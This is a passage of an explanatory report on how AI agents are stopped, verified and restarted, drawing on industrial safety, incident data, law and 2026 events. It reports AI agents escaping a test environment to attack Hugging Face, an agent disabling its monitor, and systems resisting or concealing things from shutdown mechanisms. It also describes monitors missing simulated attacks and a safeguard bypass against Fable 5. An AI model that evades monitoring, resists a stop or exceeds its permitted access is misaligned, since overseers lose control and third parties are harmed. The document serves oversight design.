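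People can also misread a trigger. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure, and staff blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

Sometimes the person who sees a danger lacks the authority to order a stop. In US chemical plants, workers other than the qualified operators have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to authorize every employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of each unit to order one. A company that runs AI agents could do the same. For example, a clerk who noticed missing refunds would report them to someone on duty who could stop the agent without asking a manager.

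### The time condition

Even a correct decision is useless if it comes too late. A stop prevents a harm only if

*T*<sub>detect</sub> + *T*<sub>decide</sub> + *T*<sub>transmit</sub> + *T*<sub>halt</sub> < *T*<sub>harm</sub>,

where *T*<sub>harm</sub> is the time from the start of the trouble until the harm is done.

Suppose a monitor notices the wrong refunds after 5 minutes and the staff take 30 minutes to check its alert. Their order to stop takes a minute to reach the payment provider, which takes another minute to revoke the credential. At one $20 refund every two seconds, the agent makes 1,110 refunds in those 37 minutes, worth $22,200. If the company can afford to lose at most $10,000, it reaches that limit in just under 17 minutes, so the stop comes too late even though every part of it worked.

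The company can speed up the stop or slow down the harm. Perez points out that no rule can make a train brake faster, but a speed limit can keep the braking time short enough. If the agent may make only one refund every ten seconds, the same 37 minutes cost $4,440. If the provider holds every refund for an hour, the supervisor can still cancel all of them. Perez recommends such holding periods for irreversible harmful actions, except where the delay would be dangerous.

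OpenAI rebuilt its alert process after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios, an AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to a letter it sent to members of Congress on 2 September 2026, quoted in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026). Goryachev adds that the 30 minutes are only for checking the alert, and that OpenAI had given no figure for the total time between an alert and the agent being stopped.

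The default when the half hour runs out matters as much as the time limit. Under the process Axios describes, a responder who is still unsure has to pause the agents. An 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway used the same principle. A driver who ran over a detonator, a small warning charge on the rail, and then saw no signal had to treat that as a sign of danger.

A half-hour check would have been fast enough for the July attack, which unfolded over many hours. But OpenAI's alert came days too late, and a quick decision can't make up for that. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Because OpenAI overhauled that monitoring in response to the July attack, a new kind of attack would test it better.

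### Letting a machine decide

The main argument for automatic stops is speed. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Unlike pilots, a machine also doesn't hesitate, and chemical plants have long relied on automatic shutdowns for both reasons. Monitoring software may also detect danger that builds up through many small steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor caught about 95 per cent of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

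Other monitors have done worse against deliberate attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Researchers from METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. Anthropic published these results in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. They are a reason not to rely on a monitor alone, though they don't justify ignoring its alarms.

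False alarms are a more direct objection. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agents a day, ten of which are doing something dangerous. Its monitor catches nine of them and wrongly flags one harmless agent in a thousand. The developer then gets 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 8 per cent of alarms are real. By the threshold *N* / (*N* + *M*), stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if missing a real danger is more than about 11 times as bad as stopping needlessly. That is easily true of an agent writing code on a test server, but may not be true of a hospital's dose-checking service that has no fallback. An attacker who learns what sets off the monitor could also trigger it deliberately to shut the service down.

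Having a person review each alarm before ordering a stop doesn't fully solve this problem. A responder who dismisses 11 false alarms for every real one will probably start dismissing alarms faster. Perez also notes that human overseers tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and that their attention fades when they rarely have to act.

Who may order a stop should therefore depend on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. Software can pause a single agent immediately, and a person can then decide, within a fixed time, whether to release it or widen the stop. Only a person should shut down a service that patients depend on, unless leaving it running would be worse and there is no time to ask. OpenAI's letter mentions "tiered responses", which may mean something similar. Someone still has to set the thresholds in advance, and Goryachev observes that here a private company is setting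 them for its own system, on a timetable it controls.

### Checking who gave the order

An agent that obeys every stop order is easy to sabotage. *Agents of Chaos* (Natalie Shapira and colleagues, 2026) documents an agent that shut itself down and handed its privileges to a stranger. The agent judged who its owner was mainly from the display name and the tone of the conversation, and made no further check.

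A control program should therefore check three things before it carries out an order:

1. The order comes from the person it names. A digital signature can show this, because producing one requires a secret key, whereas anyone can type a name.
2. The order is new. A time stamp or a number that works only once prevents an attacker from copying last month's genuine order and sending it again.
3. That person may order this particular stop. A shift supervisor might be allowed to pause one agent but not to close the company's account.

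Perez argues that these checks, like the stop itself, have to work independently of the agent. If the agent could judge whether a valid order applied to it, a clever argument or a misunderstanding would be enough to cancel the stop.

Strict checks can also block someone with a good reason to stop the system. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. He would require manufacturers to fit agent-controlled equipment with a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use. Some people misuse such controls. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. British law imposes fines for using an alarm without reasonable cause, but leaves the alarms within everyone's reach.

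The two cases are easier to reconcile if a stop only halts the system. The refund company could let any employee pause the agent, but require a signed order from two managers to delete its files or transfer its accounts. A false pause would then waste some working time. Opening the pause to the whole internet would be unwise, however, because an attacker could trigger it thousands of times from another country, whereas a prankster who stops a train has to be on board.

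### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database shows which of these elements is missing in practice. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently recorded what had stopped each system or what could have. Perez set the coding rules beforehand and registered a procedure for resolving disagreements before applying it to the whole set. He excluded 187 of the 1,400 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

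The system was stopped in 241 of these incidents. Companies and other private institutions stopped 76, agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, the closest equivalent to a kill switch, stopped only 32. In the other 972 incidents, about 80 per cent of the total, nothing stopped the system. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop, so the 972 include events that were over in seconds, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016.

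In 340 of the 972, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. Either nobody had the legal authority to use or require an existing means, or the technology itself did not exist:

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
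| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The overall legal share depends heavily on one coding rule, which classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as cases of missing legal authority. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Perez acknowledges that a reader could classify many of these as technical, since no software can reliably screen out such content in advance. If all 249 were classified as technical, the legal share would fall from 80 to 41 per cent.

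The models' codings of what had stopped the system matched in 80 per cent of incidents, but their codings of whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60 per cent. Perez also re-examined 24 incidents that the models had coded the same way, chosen mainly from the harder cases, and changed the coding of five.

For agentic systems, the missing element was the technology in 30 cases and legal authority in only 5. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only 6 involved software agents. The data end in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and include only two cases of a system resisting a stop. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022. The study therefore provides little evidence about agents like the one that pays refunds.

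### What the law requires so far

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, from statutes to companies' safety policies, and found only seven with a binding provision that lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires systems to be built so that they can be halted. The proportion is low partly because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and several others are voluntary by design. He also left out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, although California has used its powers over road testing to suspend driverless taxis.

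Three of the seven reach an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. They distribute the decision differently:

| Provision | Who can order or carry out the stop | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organisation using a high-risk system | Reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk |
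| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency can require the developer, provider or user to stop | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | The developer or provider, or a state agency that orders them to act | A serious incident |

Vietnam's law allocates responsibility most fully. Korea's leaves it unclear which agency should act in an emergency, because any of them can.

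The two European duties are weaker than they look. Article 14 sets no rule for using the overseer's stop control. Article 26(5) requires a bank or hospital to suspend a system if it may be dangerous even when used according to the instructions. The provider writes those instructions, and the hospital usually can't inspect the model. The hospital may notice the first wrong doses, but it has no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere. Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

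Article 93 has been in force since August 2026 and covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Formally this is a request, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power concerns the model's presence on the European market, so it is poorly suited to halting an agent in the middle of a task.

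The United States has no general law on stopping AI. California and New York have passed laws that make large developers report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model that caused the incident. California's one binding stop provision is about labelling. If a customer alters a licensed AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

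California's legislature tried to go further with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. Developers would still have decided when to order a shutdown, but they would have had to set out the conditions in advance and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

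### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the US House of Representatives would also give that decision to the government. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

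The text of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to stop the model producing outputs, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

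- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it has to obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

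The last kind of incident is so broad that it might include an agent misunderstanding its task. But the bill may not cover the attack that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. Lawyers could argue either way, because the definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. It is also unclear whether the bill covers an unreleased model that earns no revenue.

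The Secretary can't act on risk alone, however serious. The criterion based on deaths requires that at least ten people have already died. The sabotage and concealment criteria could allow an order before anyone is hurt, provided that somebody detects what the system is doing.

Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day under the emergency provisions. A developer that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the higher fine and keep running. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

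H.R. 9917 went to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass the bill in its lame-duck session, the final weeks before newly elected members take their seats. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

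### Whether governments should have this power

A company that profits from a system has a reason to keep it running, and existing commitments do little to change that. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that several large developers have agreed to show new models to the US authorities before release, but the agreement is voluntary and includes no kill switch. A government power to order a stop would also help when the party that sees the danger doesn't control the machines. For example, if a government with this power had learned where the agents attacking Hugging Face were running, it could have ordered OpenAI to halt them.

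Aviation regulators can already order a stop, and they have done so on incomplete evidence. In March 2019 they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. China acted first, and the United States, where Boeing is based, followed two days later. Anthropic disputed the order that led it to withdraw two AI models in June 2026, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments and wanted a statutory process for this "grounded in technical facts".

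That order also illustrates the risk of abuse. It rested on export controls, and the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. An official with a general power to stop AI systems could use it to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to help a competitor. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified.

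A public order can also do great damage even when officials act in good faith. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second order to the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs. Deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Shutting down a widely used model could affect many more businesses, with less warning.

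To limit both dangers, Perez proposes that each order name the activity it stops, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that the order is necessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency's emergency orders under the Clean Air Act are already limited in a similar way, to at most 60 days. H.R. 9917 provides for appeals and proportionate action, but its orders have no expiry date.

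Getting evidence is a harder problem than preventing abuse, because the government would depend on the developer for most of it. The bill may even discourage companies from looking for problems in their models, because a developer that discovers its model concealing something must report it, and the report can lead to a shutdown order. Protecting employees who speak up would help, and California and Connecticut have forbidden frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk.

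A government is also unlikely to act fastest. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, and DW notes that the company would still have to carry it out. When a refund goes out every two seconds, this process can't meet the time condition. It is better suited to a danger that lasts for days while the company refuses to act. Operators and their automatic monitors have to handle faster cases, so a government's power to order a stop adds to their duty to stop a system but can't replace it.

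National powers also have limited reach. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The headline refers to superintelligent systems created in the United States, which a British switch would not stop. Britain could still order companies to cut off British users or to halt models in data centres on its own territory, but it would have to ask the US government to stop a model running in Virginia.

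## Conditions for restarting

An order to stop achieves little if the system restarts before anyone has dealt with the danger. Machine builders have long had rules against this, but much server software automatically restarts whatever has stopped.

### A stop that stays in force

An emergency stop button stays down after the person lets go of it. Under ISO 13850, no start command, deliberate or accidental, may take effect until someone resets the button by hand. The reset only makes a restart possible, and someone then has to start the machine with a separate action. If people have pressed several buttons, each one needs its own reset.

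The 2006 edition of the standard allows a reset only at the place where the stop was triggered. Some machines have a rope along their length that anyone can pull to stop them. The whole rope should be visible from the point of reset, and the instructions must tell users to inspect the machine along the rope and look for the reason for the stop. Otherwise a worker at one end could reset the machine after a colleague at the other end had stopped it because of a trapped hand.

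The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) likewise requires that releasing an emergency stop not restart the machine. But the regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself after a stoppage if this creates no hazard. Operators of AI services could similarly allow automatic restarts after a crash but never after an ordered stop.

Software that restarts programs automatically may also restart one that a person deliberately stopped. In Docker, a common tool for running programs on servers, a program set to "always" restart will start again after someone stops it by hand if Docker itself restarts, for instance after a reboot. A program set to "unless-stopped" stays off. If an engineer chose "always" for an AI agent that issues refunds, a supervisor who stops the agent on Friday may find it paying customers again on Monday because the server rebooted over the weekend.

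A more dependable method is a stop record, a database entry that every copy of the agent program must check before it starts. Each stop order should have its own entry, so lifting one person's stop leaves a colleague's in force. The program shouldn't start if it can't read the database, although this means that a database failure will also prevent crashed agents from restarting.

Separating the reset from the restart is harder when the company stops an agent by revoking its credential. The agent program may still be running and retrying its 50 waiting refunds every minute. If it is, all 50 go out as soon as the company restores the credential. The supervisor therefore has to stop the program as well before she restores its access.

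A stopped system also has to stay stopped when people intervene without knowing what is holding it. Perez recounts how an engineer parked an oil train above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, with too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. Firefighters who came to put out a fire in the locomotive shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Similarly, an AI agent held only by a pause in its own program could start running again if someone reboots the server for an unrelated reason.

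### Lockout

Mechanics need more protection than a latched button, because a colleague can reset it while they are inside the machine. OSHA's *LOTO Tutorial* explains the US rules on lockout, which give control of the restart to the people it could injure. The mechanic shuts the machine down, cuts off its power at a breaker or valve, and puts her own padlock there. She then releases any stored energy and verifies that the machine is dead. She removes the lock herself when the work is finished. If five people work on the machine, each attaches a lock, and it stays off until the last one has finished.

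OSHA doesn't count a push button as a way of isolating a machine from its power. Similarly, the "pause" button on an agent's control panel only sends the program a signal, whereas revoking the agent's access at the payment provider cuts it off. The tutorial also distinguishes locks from tags, which are only warnings and may create a false sense of security. A message in the staff chat asking nobody to restart the agent is like a tag, because it doesn't prevent anyone from doing so.

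It is less obvious who should hold the keys needed to restart an AI service. An employee who is correcting refunds by hand has a good claim to one, because a restarted agent could pay the same customers again while she works. At a hospital, the chief pharmacist might hold one for the dose-checking service. The head of customer service could hold one on behalf of ten thousand customers, since they can't each have their own.

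Keyholders can be ill or on holiday. OSHA lets an employer remove an absent worker's lock under a procedure prepared in advance, after verifying that she isn't on the site and making every reasonable effort to contact her. She must also be told of the removal before she resumes work. This procedure doesn't cover a keyholder who refuses to allow a restart. A mechanic eventually finishes a repair, but a customers' representative might never be satisfied, so the company also needs someone who can decide such disputes.

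### What to establish before a restart

Before an agent that has done harm goes back to work, five things should be true:

1. The operators have preserved the evidence.
2. They know the cause.
3. They have dealt with pending tasks and old credentials.
4. They have corrected the fault and tested the correction.
5. Someone other than the party eager to resume has agreed.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July 2026 without most of these conditions in place, and the agents had a new message board by the end of the next day.

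Preserving evidence has to come first because the later steps destroy it. Investigators need the logs, the agent's memory files, the queue of tasks, and the exact versions of the program and the model's weights. Several firms hold these records, and some delete them on a schedule that continues after the system is stopped. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model to study attacks on the safeguards. If a developer deletes such data after 30 days, someone has to suspend the deletion at the start of any longer investigation.

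Keeping records has drawbacks. They contain private information, and Anthropic acknowledges that its retention rule carries "real costs" with customers. Copying them also takes time. If the agent keeps working during the five minutes the supervisor spends saving its state, it makes another 150 refunds, worth $3,000. She should block the payments first, then copy the state, then kill the process.

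A fault that isn't found before a restart can recur, as one did at the Salem reactor. But the cause of a model's error can't always be found. The model's output depends on billions of weights and often varies from one run to the next, so the same input may never reproduce the error. A company that insisted on a full explanation might never restart its agent.

For the Boeing 787 and 737 MAX, aviation regulators took the reasonable approach of requiring proof that the risk was gone, without making the aircraft's return depend on a finished accident investigation. Perez describes how they grounded the 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents and let each aircraft fly again once its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method. Similarly, the payment provider could refuse any refund to an account other than the one that made the purchase. This would stop money from going to the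 wrong accounts whatever the cause, but it wouldn't catch wrong amounts, which the same hidden fault might also produce.

Pending tasks and credentials can make the problem recur even after a good repair. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started, and that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. An ordinary agent leaves queued refunds and saved passwords. Deleting all of them would leave customers from number 5,001 onwards without the $20 they are owed, and could break other programs that use the same passwords. It is better to hold the tasks, check each against the provider's records, and give the agent a new credential that nothing else uses.

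Testing the correction delays the agent's return to service, and a short test may miss a rare fault. The company can limit the delay by letting the corrected agent handle a hundred customers before the rest. Sometimes a correction doesn't require a stop. Perez notes that when Tesla recalled two million cars over their Autosteer feature, the cars stayed on the road and received new alerts and restrictions as a software update. Leaving a system running until it is corrected makes sense only if a few more days of the faulty version is an acceptable risk.

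On the last condition, a finance director with thousands of late refunds will probably read the test results generously. An outside reviewer has the opposite bias, since she may be blamed for a bad restart and gets no credit for a good one, and she knows less about the system. A deadline and a duty to give written reasons would help, but her silence shouldn't count as agreement, because the system could then be restarted just because she was too busy to respond.

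### Short halts and investigated stops

Strict conditions for restarting can make people reluctant to stop an agent. Suppose leaving a faulty agent running would cost the company $100,000 (*M*), and each idle day costs $1,000. If a needless stop lasts one day, its cost (*N*) is $1,000, and stopping is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds *N* / (*N* + *M*), or about 1 per cent. If every stop leads to a two-week investigation, *N* is $14,000 and the threshold rises to 12 per cent. If a stop lasts only 15 minutes, the threshold is about 0.01 per cent.

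Stock markets use short halts for this reason. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index normally suspends trading for 15 minutes. Trading then resumes whether or not anyone has explained the fall. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day.

Gruetzemacher likens his automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control to these market halts, because both reset quickly. He also likens them to emergency reactor shutdowns, but that comparison is weaker, because Salem's quick return to service left both faulty breakers in place. A short halt is enough only if the interruption itself removes the cause, or if nothing was wrong to begin with:

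| Incident | What the interruption does | Suitable stop |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents endlessly send each other the same task | Breaks the loop, if the program also clears the queue | Short halt |
| A rush of genuine claims takes the agent over its hourly payment limit | Gives staff time to check the claims | Short halt |
| Refunds go to the wrong accounts | Delays the next wrong refund | Investigation |
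| The agent has switched off its monitor or created an extra account | Leaves its other preparations in place | Investigation, with all its credentials revoked |

Operators often can't tell which kind of incident they face. They could begin with a short halt and turn it into an investigated stop if the same alarm returns within a day, much as stock market halts lengthen when prices keep falling. If anything suggests that the agent has interfered with its monitor, they should skip the short halt, because an agent that looks normal after 15 minutes may only be waiting.

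### Resuming or starting afresh

An agent that resumes from its saved state keeps its notes, its conversation and its place in the task list, while one that starts afresh has only its original instructions. Resuming is quicker, but the saved state may contain the fault that led to the shutdown.

Starting a new session clears a bad state but doesn't fix the process that produced it. Yue's email agent was deleting emails after a summary of its context lost her instruction to wait. If it had resumed from that summary, it would have carried on deleting. A new session would have begun with the instruction in place, but her inbox would have filled the context window again, and the next summary might have lost the instruction too.

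Suppose the refund agent's memory file holds 400 notes, and the company suspects that one of them is causing the agent to send money to the wrong accounts. The company can test two copies of the agent on the same 200 past cases, one with the memory and one without. Neither copy should have a working credential, and each should go through the cases several times because outputs vary. If only the copy with the memory makes the error, the fault is probably in the notes. If both make it, the company should check the model, the program and the data. If neither does, the memory could still be at fault, because the harmful note may affect only a customer who isn't among the 200.

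The company then has to decide whether to keep the agent's memory without knowing whether the memory is at fault. If a bad note would cost another $22,200 before the next stop, and an empty memory would cost $4,000 in repeated work, resuming with the memory intact is cheaper only if the chance that it is at fault is below 18 per cent. An empty memory isn't safe either, because an agent with no record of its first 4,999 refunds may pay them again.

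It is usually better to start afresh and rebuild what the agent needs from records it didn't write. The list of completed refunds should come from the payment provider. Staff can restore the notes they can trace to a genuine customer request or a colleague's instruction, and leave out the rest. Checking the notes at two minutes each takes over 13 hours, which is a reason to have the agent record the source of each note when it saves it. If the agent has also been trained on its mistakes, the company has to roll back its weights.

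### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The two models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 came back in stages, on conditions that the US government set. Perez observes that rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of structured reopening.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

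According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on Thursday evening that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. At 1 p.m., according to a company source, the government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving further details. Fable was still running when the deadline passed. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

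The Commerce Department's order was an export control that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

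Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether there was a fault to correct. Anthropic said that the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up only minor weaknesses. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that Anthropic would have avoided the order if it had promptly fixed the problem or paused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every model the company tested, including several much weaker ones, could reproduce the report's single demonstration of an attack.

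Anthropic fixed the disputed fault anyway. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings about serious attacks on the safeguards.

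Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared it for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government had replaced a rule based on users' nationality, which Anthropic couldn't enforce, with an enforceable list of approved organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

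Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the original order and also decided that the conditions for lifting it had been met. He relied on an evaluation by his department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the safeguards, is also part of the department. Anthropic, which was eager to resume, therefore didn't approve its own restart, but the department that had ordered the stop also set the conditions afterwards and judged whether Anthropic met them. No other agency reviewed the original decision either, and the bureau's head told Congress that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

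It is hard to tell what persuaded the department. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which doesn't explain why Fable had to be withdrawn on 12 June but could return on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. These are promises about the company's conduct, not findings about the models, and Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. By contrast, the 737 MAX directive specified the corrections every aircraft needed before it could fly again, so any airline could check its own fleet against the directive.

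## Verifying that a stop works

Before relying on a stop, an operator has to know whether the mechanism will work and whether the model will accept the order. After a real stop, the operator also has to check whether everything has stopped. Evidence on one of these points doesn't settle the others. The Salem reactor, for example, shut down on 22 February 1983 even though both of its automatic breakers had failed. Similarly, an AI agent may agree to stop in every test even though the program meant to kill it no longer works.

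### Testing the whole path

A full test covers every step from the event that would start a real emergency to the point where the harm would end. The company could plant an obviously wrong refund to an account it owns, then check that the monitor raises an alert, the alert reaches the supervisor, her login works, and the payment provider revokes the credential and rejects the agent's next request. Running the kill command on an idle agent tests only one of the six links in the stop path.

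The company should also measure how long the stop takes, because a stop that comes too late doesn't prevent the harm. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, points out that withdrawing a permit may prevent the next dangerous step, but an operation already under way may need its own protective action. So the company should also test the stop while the agent is halfway through a batch, when the provider has accepted only some of the refunds.

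A drill on the live system finds problems that a test copy doesn't have, such as a forgotten server, a password that expired last month or a new employee on the night shift. An announced drill mainly tests the machinery, while an unannounced one also tests whether people notice the alert and dare to act on it. At one refund every two seconds, a ten-minute drill delays 300 refunds. Stopping one agent at a time is less disruptive, but it doesn't test whether the company can stop all of them at once. Some drills should also include a reboot, because software set to "always" restart brings a stopped agent back at that point.

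Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how it responds. Netflix made the practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random during working hours. To test the refund agent's stop path, engineers might disconnect the network, crash one of the three permission servers or set a clock back, and order a stop each time. The list of faults usually comes from failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers write down how each component can fail, such as a valve sticking open or shut. Thomas (2017), in a lecture on safety-critical systems, warns that most such analyses rely on intuition and judgement, so the list will probably have gaps. The number of tests also grows quickly when faults are combined. If each of the six links can fail in three ways, there are 18 single faults and 135 pairs of faults in different links.

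### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a stop fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, when n is large, n tests without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is a rounding of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. It therefore takes about 300 clean tests to bound the failure rate at 1 per cent and about 3,000 to bound it at 1 in 1,000. Running 3,000 tests would take 58 years at one a week, or 125 days at one an hour. If one test fails, the 1 in 1,000 bound requires about 4,700 tests in all. Twelve clean monthly drills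 rule out only failure rates above 22 per cent.

The confidence level describes the test method. A stop that fails more than once in 1,000 uses has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. This doesn't mean that a stop that passes all 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of failing no more than once in 1,000 uses. The calculation also doesn't show whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is low enough. Thomas calls "how safe is safe enough" a social question rather than a scientific or engineering one.

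The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that the failure rate stays the same, and that the tests resemble real use. AI systems strain all three assumptions:

- If the company runs all 3,000 tests in one hour, they share one login system. That system may be down for nine hours a year, and the whole series would almost certainly miss it.
- An update can change the failure rate, and the count then starts again. A company that tests hourly and updates weekly has at most 168 tests of each version, which bounds the failure rate at only 1.8 per cent. This is a good reason to keep the stop software separate from the agent and change it rarely.
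- Real stops happen at bad moments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an internal service so heavily that it crashed. A stop path that depended on such a service could pass every test on a quiet day and fail in the emergency.

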